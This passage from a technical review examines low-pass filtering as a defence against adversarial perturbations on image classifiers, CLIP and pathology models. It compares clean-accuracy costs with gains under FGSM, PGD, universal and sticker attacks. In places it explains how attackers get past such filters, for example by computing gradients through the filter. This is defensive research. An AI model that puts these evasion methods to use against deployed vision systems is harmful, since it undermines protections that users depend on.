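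A cut-off tuned on one attack is fitted to that attack's spectrum and strength. In the linear model with a flat classifier gradient, reducing the radius from 40 to 20 lowers the damage of a filter-unaware attack from 13% to 3% of its unfiltered value, but lowers that of a filter-aware attack only from 36% to 18%. A sweep that reuses stored perturbations makes the smaller radius look four times safer, but it is only twice as safe against an attacker who adapts. Recomputing the attack for every candidate cut-off with the filter in place corrects this, but multiplies the computation the sweep needs. Shaham and colleagues tuned all their defences, including the disc of radius 65, on grey-box attacks, which ignore the filter. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok expected their blur to do poorly against low-frequency attacks, a weakness that a sweep with FGSM could not reveal.

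### Filtering at test time or retraining

A developer can put the filter in front of a trained classifier or retrain the classifier on filtered pictures. Shaham and colleagues took the first approach, using publicly available network weights. It takes minutes to set up and suits models that are too expensive to retrain, but the classifier then receives blurrier pictures than it was trained on.

Retraining lets the model learn to use what remains in the passband. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues got higher accuracy under attack when they filtered radio signals in training as well as in testing. Ziyadinov and Tereshonok blurred only part of the training set, by random amounts up to a tenth of the picture's size, and left the rest sharp. Their networks then tolerated a wider range of blurs, so the exact cut-off mattered less. But on photographs of rock-paper-scissors gestures, with attacks stronger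 than 3% of the brightness range, filtering helped the network trained only on sharp pictures more than the one trained on the mixture.

The MobileNet experiments showed that retraining also makes the model more sensitive to changes inside the passband, where a filter-aware attacker works. Adversarial training can counter this, and Zhang, Jung and Liang added it by computing attacks through their filter at each training step. Bu and colleagues object that any input filter, with or without retraining, permanently destroys information and needs a new cut-off for each dataset, so they moved the filter inside the network.

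The choice also affects how to interpret a test. Liu and colleagues retrained a classifier on pictures that had passed through their JPEG defence, then attacked it with perturbations computed on the original classifier. To succeed, those perturbations had to remain effective after both the compression and the change of weights, so the resulting accuracy does not isolate the effect of the compression. Isolating it would also require the retrained classifier's accuracy on the same attacked pictures without the defensive compression.

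## What filtering costs on clean inputs

A low-pass filter often changes a photograph more than an attack does. For a 224-pixel picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, keeping only the disc of radius 40 from the worked example removes 22% of the contrast energy under the $1/f^2$ law. This moves a typical pixel by about 30 of the 255 brightness steps. Under a $1/f^3$ law, a typical pixel moves by about 8 steps, which is the most an attack at 8/255 may move any pixel. Most pictures still keep their labels because the filter's changes are not optimised to cause errors. How far clean accuracy falls depends on how much the classifier relied on the deleted content.

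### Content that people barely see

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into the part of the spectrum inside a disc of radius $r$ and the part outside it. At $r = 12$ the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. The paper shows eight test pictures for which a ResNet-18 labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part. Eight selected pictures aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, but in these cases a low-pass filter would have made the network mislabel pictures that a person would still recognise.

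The paper also argues that if a model labels a picture correctly but its low-pass copy wrongly, the copy is an adversarial example for any budget at least as large as the distance between the two. At such a budget, the model cannot be both accurate and robust on that picture. The argument is sound, but the distance is usually larger than the standard budgets allow.

The extreme-filtering tests of Yin and colleagues, who filtered both the training and test pictures, showed that ImageNet models can reach about 50% accuracy on high frequencies alone, where guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. In a second experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks only on the high-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 pictures but tested them on unfiltered pictures. These networks scored 94% to 99% on their filtered training pictures but only 9% to 20% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. The low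 test scores need not contradict the ImageNet result, because the unfiltered pictures contained strong low-frequency content that was absent from the training pictures.

Networks trained only on low frequencies did better on unfiltered pictures, scoring 61.7% at $r = 4$ and 77.1% at $r = 16$. An ordinary network scored 85.6%. At $r = 16$ the disc removes only the corners of the spectrum, so some of the 8.5-point gap probably comes from the mismatch between training and test pictures rather than from missing information. Filtering in general lowers clean accuracy for these two reasons, and retraining can fix only the mismatch, because it can't restore information that the filter has deleted.

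### Models trained behind a filter

Training and testing a model with the same filter allows the cost of filtering to be measured without a mismatch between training and test images. Yin and colleagues did this with a filter that kept the central 15 × 15 of 32 × 32 frequency coefficients on CIFAR-10 and the central 45 × 45 of 224 × 224 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10, roughly doubling the error rate, and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

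The drop in ImageNet accuracy is small considering that the filter deleted 96% of the coefficients. A high-pass front end lowered accuracy by 1.2 points while deleting fewer than 1% of the coefficients, those with zero frequency in at least one direction. Yin and colleagues argue that a model can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

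They also tested the models on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain test pictures spoiled by noise, blur, weather and compression at five levels of severity. The accuracies, in per cent, include some large changes in both directions:

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 70.8 |
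| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 41.9 | 60.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 48.9 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 84.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Changed brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 69.8 | 62.1 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 57.2 | 40.3 |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3 | 83.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 |

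Blur mostly removes content that the filter would have removed anyway, so the filtered model receives nearly the same picture whether or not the image is blurred. Fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies, which are all the filtered model receives. For an outdoor camera, the low-pass model's 17-point loss in fog could matter more than its 5-point loss on clean pictures. On ImageNet, the high-pass front end instead raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6%.

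The gains against noise are modest because noise with a flat spectrum also has energy in the passband. Training on noisy pictures without a filter gave higher accuracy than the low-pass front end on both noisy and clean pictures, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it reached 92.3% under shot noise and 93.7% on clean pictures.

Frequency does not explain every result. JPEG compression removes fine detail, much as blur does, but the filtered model did better than the ordinary one on compressed CIFAR-10 pictures and worse on compressed ImageNet pictures. Harsh compression also coarsens low-frequency coefficients, but that should hurt the filtered model on both datasets, so it would not explain the difference.

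Training does not easily remove the weakness in fog either. Yin and colleagues trained an unfiltered CIFAR-10 model on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### Filters in front of unchanged models

Adding a filter to a trained model also creates a mismatch between the data it was trained on and the filtered inputs it receives. Inception-v3 lost 10.1 points of accuracy on clean inputs in an experiment by Shaham and colleagues, which tested only one filter on one model.

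Wang, Wu and colleagues smoothed a trained network's first-layer kernels instead of filtering the images. They added to each weight $\rho$ times the sum of its eight neighbours, which makes the first layer respond less to high frequencies. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.6% to 81.5% at $\rho = 0.1$ and to 63.1% at $\rho = 1$. Some of the loss may come from a change in overall gain, because the formula does not rescale the new weights. An adversarially trained network lost only 6.9 points at $\rho = 1$, from 70.7% to 63.8%, as one would expect if it already relied less on high frequencies.

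The most detailed recent figures are for CLIP. Nie and colleagues used the Gaussian blur of Ziyadinov and Tereshonok as a baseline on 16 datasets, without retraining CLIP. Clean accuracy changed as follows, in per cent:

| Datasets | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 76.7 → 74.8 | 79.4 → 78.6 | 83.7 → 84.0 |
| Fine-grained classes | 71.8 → 62.0 | 76.2 → 68.2 | 84.2 → 78.8 |
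| Scenes | 38.8 → 36.2 | 40.3 → 37.0 | 45.3 → 44.2 |
| Specialised domains | 35.9 → 33.7 | 39.2 → 37.1 | 46.8 → 44.5 |

Every version of CLIP lost the most accuracy on the fine-grained datasets, which cover pet breeds, flower species, dishes and car models, though the largest version lost less than the others. With ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.0% on car models and from 88.9% to 79.4% on pets. On aircraft models, which Nie and colleagues count as a specialised domain, it fell from 23.1% to 17.8%, a loss of nearly a quarter of CLIP's correct answers. On STL10, which has ten broad classes such as "ship" and "bird", accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On ImageNet it fell by 5.8 points, perhaps because the classes include more than a hundred dog breeds.

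*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same filter results, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication. Both papers report an average clean accuracy of 56.7% for the filter with ViT-B/16, but the 16 individual results average 60.4%, which makes the average drop 3.2 points rather than 6.9.

A small loss in accuracy does not always mean that the filter is harmless. On PCAM, a two-class test on tissue images, CLIP scored 48.4% without the filter and 48.6% with it. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so there was no accuracy above chance for the filter to reduce.

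### Small objects, mammograms and print

Low-pass filtering harms object detection more than broad classification because many of the objects are small. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran an unchanged detector on 5,000 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them. The score dropped from 35.6 to 27.5 when they kept only frequencies up to 128 cycles per picture, and to 10.7 when they kept only the higher frequencies. The detector did better on some objects in 1,684 of the low-pass pictures, which the researchers could not explain.

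Lost information can be separated from mismatch most clearly in mammograms. For *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read 720 breast examinations, each blurred by a randomly chosen amount, and neural networks classified the same examinations at every level of blur. The researchers analysed microcalcifications, which are calcium deposits that appear as tiny white specks, separately from a second kind of lesion. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at recognising malignant microcalcifications, and training the networks on blurred images helped only slightly because the filter had destroyed information that the task needs.

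Blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists' readings of soft-tissue lesions, which are larger and more diffuse, but it worsened the networks' performance. Networks trained on blurred images separated malignant from non-malignant cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones, so the earlier loss came mostly from the mismatch between sharp training images and blurred test images. The high-frequency content that the original networks had relied on lay largely outside the regions that radiologists found suspicious.

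If the researchers had pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks would have appeared about equally sensitive to blur. The study included only 26 malignant breasts with microcalcifications, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. Still, a developer who judged a filter only by average accuracy could easily miss its effect on microcalcifications.

For printed text, a short calculation gives the limit. A capital E consists of three bars and two gaps, or about 2.5 cycles from top to bottom. In a square picture $N$ pixels wide, with a cut-off of $r_0$ cycles per picture, the bars stay distinct only if the letter's height $h$ in pixels satisfies

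$$h \ge \frac{2.5\,N}{r_0}.$$

With no filter, $r_0$ is $N/2$ and the smallest legible E is 5 pixels tall. Its three bars and two gaps are each one pixel thick, so they alternate at the highest frequency the picture can hold. Removing the upper half of the frequencies doubles the minimum height to 10 pixels.

Current vision-language models can read very small text. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) found that they begin to fail on clean digital text at a height of about 5 pixels. Text that small uses the whole spectrum, so any low-pass filter would remove part of its signal.

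In real scenes the models began to fail at about 20 pixels. Tang and Shin tested this on videos in which the person filming walked backwards from an object with writing on it, so the text shrank and blurred. Motion blur and poor focus are low-pass filters. Together with glare, viewing angle and video compression, they probably account for much of the difference between 5 and 20 pixels.

Some models lose less accuracy than others because they made little use of the detail that filtering removes. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, asked 15 vision-language models about the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest on clean images, at 66.7%, and blur lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 51.1% and was the most stable under degradation, but it was almost perfect on colour and not far above the 25% guessing rate on font,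 size and style.

### Image size and the meaning of a cut-off

The effect of a cut-off in cycles per picture depends on the picture's size. A radius of 16 covers the full frequency range of a CIFAR-10 picture in each direction, but only a seventh of the range for a 224-pixel picture. In the text calculation, a radius of 40 keeps an E legible down to 14 pixels tall in a 224-pixel picture. At the same radius, the letter would need to be more than 60 pixels tall in a screenshot 1,000 pixels wide, which is larger than most headlines.

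This also makes Yin and colleagues' two filters hard to compare. The CIFAR-10 filter kept frequencies up to 7 cycles per picture out of a possible 16, and the ImageNet filter kept them up to 22 out of 112. The ImageNet filter therefore kept a smaller share of the available range, even though its cutoff was higher in cycles per picture. As a result, the accuracy losses of 3.9 and 5.4 points can't be used to tell which dataset depends more on fine detail.

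Enlarging a picture adds pixels but no detail. A CIFAR-10 picture has almost no content above 16 cycles, even after enlargement to the 224 pixels that CLIP takes as input, so a mild filter mostly removes artefacts of the enlargement. That is probably why blurring raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 88.1% to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 63.4% on CIFAR-100 in tests by Nie and colleagues. The average loss across the general-object datasets was 0.8 points with these two included and 2.3 points on the other four alone.

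Where the physical scale is known, a cut-off can refer to the object itself. The mammogram researchers set theirs in cycles per millimetre of breast and converted it with

$$D_0^{\text{img}} = D_0 \cdot \alpha \cdot \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the shorter side of the image in pixels and $\beta$ is the width of a pixel in millimetres. Suppose an image has 2,000 pixels of 0.1 mm on its shorter side. A cut-off of one cycle per millimetre is then 200 cycles per picture. Halving the resolution leaves this number unchanged, because the picture still covers 200 mm. Cropping the image to 100 mm lowers it to 100, and a developer who kept the old setting of 200 would let through detail twice as fine as intended.

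### Ways to lower the cost

Retraining helps most when the loss comes from mismatch. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues' MobileNet experiment, it more than doubled accuracy on strongly filtered pictures. It can also teach a model to make better use of the information that remains after filtering. After Tang and Shin fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on their blurred video frames, the 8-billion-parameter version scored higher on the video test than 20 commercially served models, including GPT-6 Astra. Part of this skill is guessing from context, which works for the standard headings on a food label but presumably much less well for a serial number. But retraining is expensive and makes the model more sensitive inside the passband.

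A milder filter keeps more of both the picture and the perturbation. Bu and colleagues measured this trade-off in adversarially trained networks that filter their feature maps. Raising the cut-off from an eighth of the spectrum's length to a half increased clean accuracy from 80.3% to 82.6% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point. The trade-off can be much steeper when the filter is applied to the input of an ordinary network. In the worked example, doubling the radius from 40 to 80 lets through about a fifth more of the picture's contrast energy but four times as much of a perturbation with a flat spectrum.

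Another option is to weaken high frequencies without deleting them. The module of Bu and colleagues splits each feature map $x$ into a low-pass part $\hat{x}$ and the remainder, and recombines them as

$$\alpha \hat{x} + (1 - \alpha)(x - \hat{x}),$$

with a learned $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. Their network reached 85.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 81.1% for a rival method that filters the input images, and did slightly better under AutoAttack too. The two methods also differ in how they train the network, so the filter's position may not explain the whole gap. The module has to be in place during training, which rules it out for a finished model.

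Finally, a defence can treat only suspicious inputs, so that most clean ones are left unchanged. The full defence of Nie and colleagues, which includes a test for suspicious inputs, lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 62.9%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues edit one of CLIP's inner layers and detect suspicious inputs by their effect on it. With their defence, the average fell to 61.1%. This approach depends on the detector being right, but it will sometimes flag a clean picture, and an attacker who knows about it can try to evade it. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a PGD attack on ImageNet to also evade their detector, their defence's robust accuracy dropped from 39.6% to 27.2%.

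## Tests against attacks made without knowledge of the filter

Attacks made without knowledge of the filter are the easiest kind of test for a low-pass defence, because they use part of the perturbation budget on frequencies that the filter removes. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy in 2016 and Das and colleagues in 2017 proposed the earliest such defences, which compress each image with JPEG before classification. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they appeared before Mądry and colleagues proposed PGD as the strongest gradient attack.

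### Six defences on two Inception networks

Shaham and colleagues made a fuller comparison in 2018. They took 1,000 pictures from the NIPS 2017 security competition and attacked them with FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM and C&W, using the gradients of Inception-v3. They passed the attacked pictures through one of six defences and gave them to an unmodified classifier. In the grey-box test, the classifier was Inception-v3 itself. In the black-box test, it was Inception-v4, a related network whose gradients the attacks had not used.

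Three of the defences were the low-pass disc of radius 65, JPEG at quality 23 and wavelet soft-thresholding. The wavelet approximation shrinks a picture to a quarter of its pixels and enlarges it again, so it is also a kind of low-pass filter. The other two used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors and drops the rest. One version treated the rows of each picture as the vectors, and the other used patches of 13 × 13 pixels. Clean accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

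| Defence | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.7 |
| Soft-thresholding | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Wavelet approximation | 90.1 | 93.3 |
| JPEG | 88.3 | 91.2 |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| PCA on rows | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| PCA on patches | 73.0 | 81.1 |

In the grey-box test, JPEG matched or beat every other defence for most attacks and perturbation sizes. Soft-thresholding and patch PCA did better than JPEG only against large FGSM perturbations. The low-pass filter reduced clean accuracy more than JPEG did and usually protected no better, even though Shaham and colleagues had tuned its radius on this very test.

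Almost any change to the picture can undo a C&W attack. In the linear model, a C&W perturbation with the setting that Shaham and colleagues used does just enough damage to reach the threshold, so a filter that removes even a little of the damage restores the label, provided that it does not harm the picture itself. To get stronger attacks, they multiplied the C&W perturbations by constants. If a filter leaves a share $\rho$ of the damage, the perturbation must be $1/\rho$ times its minimum size to survive. Inception-v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, in which a disc of radius 65 keeps about 15% of the coefficients. With a flat gradient, $\rho$ is also about 15%, so a C&W perturbation would have to be nearly seven times its minimum size.

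The low-pass filter did worse in the black-box tests. Shaham and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by its $\ell_2$ norm divided by that of the picture. Below a ratio of 0.08, the attacks lowered the accuracy of Inception-v4 only modestly, and no defence helped. For pictures with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM reaches that ratio when it moves each pixel by about 11/255. Around this ratio, JPEG began to help against FGSM and iterated FGSM, but it did poorly against C&W. Soft-thresholding helped against iterated FGSM and C&W. The low-pass filter and both PCA defences did poorly against all three attacks.

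Part of the reason is that the filter lowers Inception-v4's accuracy on clean images to 89.0%, so it can hardly help against an attack that leaves accuracy above that level.

The linear model suggests a second reason. Let $g'$ be the gradient of the second network and $\delta$ a perturbation computed on the first. The transferred damage is $g' \cdot \delta$ before filtering and $g' \cdot P\delta$ after, which is the passband's share of the same sum. If the two networks' gradients are similar mainly at low frequencies, most of the sum may come from the passband, even when most of the energy of $\delta$ does not. The filter would then remove much of the perturbation without greatly reducing the damage to the second network. Shaham and colleagues did not measure this similarity, so the explanation is a guess.

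### The Alibaba contest

Filtering did much better against black-box attacks in the Alibaba contest of 2019. Zhang, Jung and Liang built their square filter into a ResNet-18, trained it on about 11,000 product pictures and came fifth. They compared these versions of their entry:

| Defence | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training | 10.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 15.0 |
| Both | 19.1 |
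| Several models with both and different cut-offs | 19.8 |

The winning team scored 20.1. For each attack on each of 550 test pictures, a model received the size of the perturbation as its score if it answered correctly, and zero otherwise. The score is therefore not an accuracy, and a model could reach 15 by answering correctly despite a few large perturbations or many moderate ones.

The filter alone added 12.9 to the score and adversarial training alone added 8.0. Together they added 17.0, which is somewhat less than the sum, so their benefits partly overlap, but using both works better than using either alone. A smaller filter radius raised the score further but lowered clean accuracy.

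Training probably explains part of the contrast with the Inception results. Shaham and colleagues put the filter in front of an already trained network, whereas the contest entry could learn to classify filtered pictures. Training behind a filter also changes the network's weights, which alone can make perturbations computed on another network less likely to transfer. The contest scores do not separate this effect from that of removing high frequencies. The filter scored higher than adversarial training, but the attackers had no gradients from the defended model, so the result does not settle which defence is better.

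### FGSM with large steps

Ziyadinov and Tereshonok reported some of the largest gains for a plain filter. They computed FGSM perturbations, added them to the test pictures and then applied a Gaussian blur. They tested one of their networks, a small convolutional classifier, on Natural Images, a set of 6,899 pictures in eight classes. With a step of 5% of the brightness range, or about 13/255, the network's accuracy was 20.6% without the blur and 91.3% with it. With a step of 20%, the blur still raised accuracy from 18.8% to 89.4%.

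On photographs of rock-paper-scissors gestures, the same network's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 94.7% at a step of 5% and from 57.6% to 73.8% at 20%. For the larger network EfficientNetB3 on ImageNet, the blur raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.1% at 15% and from 48.1% to 72.0% at 20%.

The attack on ImageNet was weak. A step of 15% is about 38/255, almost five times the usual budget of 8/255, yet the network without the blur still classified more than two thirds of the pictures correctly. FGSM uses the gradient at the original picture, which may predict the loss poorly after such a large step.

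Ziyadinov and Tereshonok expected their filter to also work against PGD, C&W and DeepFool, but left those tests for later. They blurred part of the training set, so their gains come from both the filter and training on blurred images.

### PGD and AutoAttack on CLIP

Nie and colleagues ran the missing PGD test in 2026, using this Gaussian blur as a baseline for CLIP without retraining the model. The attacks maximise CLIP's loss without including the filter in the calculation, so this is a grey-box test. The blur raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 34.5% against ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the same figures for the same model, but again this is not an independent replication.

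The gain varied widely between datasets. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 77.6% on STL10 and from 0 to 30.5% on ImageNet, but only to 16.9% on car models and 7.2% on aircraft models. A small loss of accuracy on clean pictures did not guarantee much protection. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, the blur lowered clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 41.6%, but accuracy under attack was 4.9%.

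Nie and colleagues also ran 50-step attacks at 4/255, which reduced unprotected CLIP to 0.0% on every group of datasets. With the blur, accuracy in per cent was:

| Datasets | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 78.6 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 30.8 |
| Fine-grained classes | 68.2 | 32.6 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Scenes | 37.0 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Specialised domains | 37.1 | 21.8 | 18.6 | 16.7 |

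(The column for 1/255 averages the individual datasets in each group.)

As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell most on the fine-grained datasets, where blurring had also reduced clean accuracy the most. CLIP presumably separates the classes in these datasets by smaller margins, since a small perturbation is enough to change its prediction from one car model to another.

PCAM, a two-class tissue test on which CLIP does no better than guessing, makes the last row look steadier than it is. At 1/255, the blur brought accuracy on PCAM back to 48.4%, which is roughly chance, while the other three specialised datasets averaged 12.9%.

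A larger budget can overcome a filter even if the attacker doesn't know about it. Suppose the filter leaves 10% of such an attack's damage, as a disc of radius 40 would for a 224-pixel picture if the gradient is spread evenly across frequencies. An attack at 4/255 then does as much damage as an unfiltered one at about 0.4/255. Unprotected CLIP is nearly always wrong at 1/255, so 0.4/255 is probably enough to fool it on many pictures.

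For the AutoAttack column, Nie and colleagues ran only APGD, one of the four attacks in the set. They left out Square Attack, which matters for a low-pass defence because Ziyadinov and Tereshonok said their filter would handle it badly.

The blur was a decent baseline compared with other defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged. On general objects under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 30.8%, slightly above R-TPT's 28.4%. R-TPT retunes CLIP's text prompts for every picture, which takes 176 milliseconds, compared with 3 for plain CLIP. But on the fine-grained datasets, R-TPT reached 42.8%, about five times the blur's accuracy.

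The blur protected larger versions of CLIP better. At 1/255, average accuracy was 24.7% for ViT-B/32, 34.5% for ViT-B/16 and about 48% for ViT-L/14. Better performance on blurred pictures explains only part of this difference, because these accuracies are 44%, 57% and 71% of what each model scored on blurred pictures without an attack. The linear model does not explain the rest, since the share of gradient energy at low frequencies is almost the same in all three. The largest model may make its decisions by wider margins.

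### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. It suits an attacker who cannot run an optimisation for every input, and it may not have the same spectrum as ordinary PGD perturbations.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, computed such a pattern for tissue images. Pathology foundation models are large networks that turn a microscope image into features for many diagnostic tasks. Using 900 images and a limit of 20/255, they optimised the pattern to change the features produced by one of these models, UNI2-h, as much as possible. This took about 13 minutes. On new images, the pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11%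 expected from guessing among the nine tissue classes. It also reduced the accuracy of Virchow2, which the attack had not used, from 97.2% to 25.5%. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

A low-pass filter largely restored accuracy on all seven models tested. The result is grey-box for UNI2-h and black-box for the other six. It therefore contrasts with the poor transfer results on Inception-v4. A likely reason is that the pattern contains many small dark marks that resemble cell nuclei. Pathology models all rely on nuclei, so in this case they seem to respond to the same fine detail, and the filter removes the detail that makes the attack transfer.

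Wang, Yang and colleagues nevertheless rejected the filter as clinically unacceptable, because it discards detail that a diagnosis may need. They expressed the loss as a reduction in numerical aperture, a measure of how fine a detail a microscope can resolve. Their mildest filter corresponded to an aperture of about 0.12 and their strongest to 0.025. The objection is weaker if a hospital filters only the copy that goes to the model and shows the pathologist the original. But the model would still lose the detail, and the mammogram study found that such a loss can matter for some lesions and not for others.

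Other universal perturbations have much simpler spectra. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, considered an attacker who does not know the victim's dataset, classes or image size. They trained a network to produce perturbations, each of which consisted mainly of three sine waves, one for each colour channel. A second attack that optimised only the frequency, direction and phase of the three waves worked about as well.

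Qin and colleagues did not test a filter, but a sharp low-pass filter removes any sine wave above its cut-off and leaves any below it unchanged. Its effect on this attack would therefore probably depend almost entirely on which side of the cut-off the three waves fall. Protection would change abruptly as the cut-off passed each wave's frequency, rather than smoothly as it does with flat perturbations. An attacker who did not know about the filter could get past it by happening to use waves below the cut-off.

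### Stickers on stop signs

Physical attacks put the perturbation on an object instead of in the image file. Raju and Lipasti (2019), in *BlurNet*, studied an attack that designs black and white stickers to make a traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign. The attack may alter the image only within the sign, and it penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The change can otherwise be large and plainly visible.

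Researchers who compared the spectra of a plain stop sign and one with stickers saw no clear difference, so they doubted that filtering the input would work. The shape of a sticker explains the similarity well. In one dimension, about 90% of the energy of a solid bar $w$ pixels wide lies below $1/w$ cycles per pixel. A bar eight pixels wide therefore has most of its energy in the lowest quarter of the frequency range, and a filter that removed that energy would also remove much of the sign.

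Raju and Lipasti instead blurred the feature maps, which are the outputs of the network's first layer. There the stickers appeared as isolated spikes. To compare the two positions, they computed stickers for the unprotected network and then tested them on the same network with a blur added. They call this a black-box test, but the attacker had the network's gradients, so in the terms of Shaham and colleagues it is grey-box. The test set held 40 pictures of stop signs:

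| Defence | Accuracy on plain signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3 × 3 blur on the input | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 × 5 blur on the input | 100% | 67.5% |
| 3 × 3 blur on the feature maps | 100% | 65% |
| 5 × 5 blur on the feature maps | 87.5% | 17.5% |

The defence in the last row has an impressive result, but it is also the only one that lowered accuracy on plain signs, by 12.5 points. Among the defences that kept every plain sign correct, the best blur on the feature maps beat the best blur on the input by 2.5 points, which is one picture out of 40. A fair comparison with the last row would need an input blur strong enough to lower accuracy on plain signs by the same 12.5 points.

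The advantage of blurring the feature maps rather than the input could come partly from stronger filtering. Convolutions commute, so blurring the input and then applying the first layer's kernels gives the same result as applying the kernels and then blurring, apart from effects at the borders. Any other difference must come from the layer's other operations. The layer may set negative values to zero before the blur, or it may shrink the picture, in which case a 5 × 5 blur on the feature maps covers a wider area of the original sign.

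Neither position helps much against an ordinary digital attack. Raju and Lipasti report that PGD at 8/255, which can change every pixel, broke all of their defences. They conclude that a defence should target a particular class of attack.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

A filter usually treats every input, attacked or not. Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs carry a perturbation, the filter raises accuracy on those by $G$ points, and it lowers accuracy on the others by $C$ points. Overall accuracy improves only if $pG > (1-p)C$, or

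$$p > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

For CLIP on general objects, with PGD at 4/255, $C$ is 0.8 and $G$ is 37.4, so the filter reduces total errors once more than about 2% of inputs are adversarial. On the fine-grained datasets under AutoAttack, $C$ is 8.0 and $G$ is 8.2, so about half of all inputs would have to be adversarial. These thresholds weight all errors equally. If an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary one, as it might at a border checkpoint, the filter is worth using even when a smaller share of inputs is adversarial.

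The calculation also assumes that attackers keep ignoring the filter, which is reasonable for careless or generic attacks. Someone who computes perturbations on a public copy of CLIP and spreads them widely cannot adapt them to each system's preprocessing, so the measured gains are a fair guide to what a plain blur would achieve against them. The gains do not set a lower limit on robust accuracy, because a different perturbation of the same size may get through the filter. Shaham and colleagues built one such attack themselves by filtering the gradient before using it.

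In the following table, gains and costs are in percentage points unless the entry says otherwise:

| Attack and target | Setting | Gain from the filter | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, iterated FGSM and C&W on Inception-v4 | Black-box | Poor | 7.7 |
| Alibaba contest, ResNet-18 | Black-box | Score rose from 2.0 to 15.0 | Grows as the cut-off falls |
| FGSM at 13/255, small network on Natural Images | Grey-box | 70.7 | Slight, by the researchers' account |
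| PGD at 1/255, CLIP on 16 datasets | Grey-box | 33.5 | 3.2 |
| PGD at 4/255, CLIP on general objects | Grey-box | 37.4 | 0.8 |
| PGD at 4/255, CLIP on fine-grained classes | Grey-box | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Universal pattern, seven pathology models | Grey-box for one, black-box for six | Most of the lost accuracy | Loss of fine detail |
| Stickers on stop signs, 5 × 5 input blur | Grey-box | Attack success fell by 22.5 | None on 40 pictures |

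## Tests against attacks that take the filter into account

An attacker who knows about a low-pass filter can treat it as the first layer of the model. Convolutional networks already begin with linear operations on the pixels, and the filter adds one more. If $L$ is the classifier's loss and $P$ is the filter, the defended system has loss $L(Px)$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, L(Px) = P^\top (\nabla L)(Px).$$

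The attacker filters the picture, runs the classifier on the result, computes the gradient with respect to the filtered picture, and then filters that gradient with $P^\top$, which is the same filter as $P$ when the mask is symmetric. PGD, C&W and AutoAttack need no other changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that computing gradients through a smooth preprocessor in this way is often enough to defeat it.

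### Attacking through JPEG's rounding

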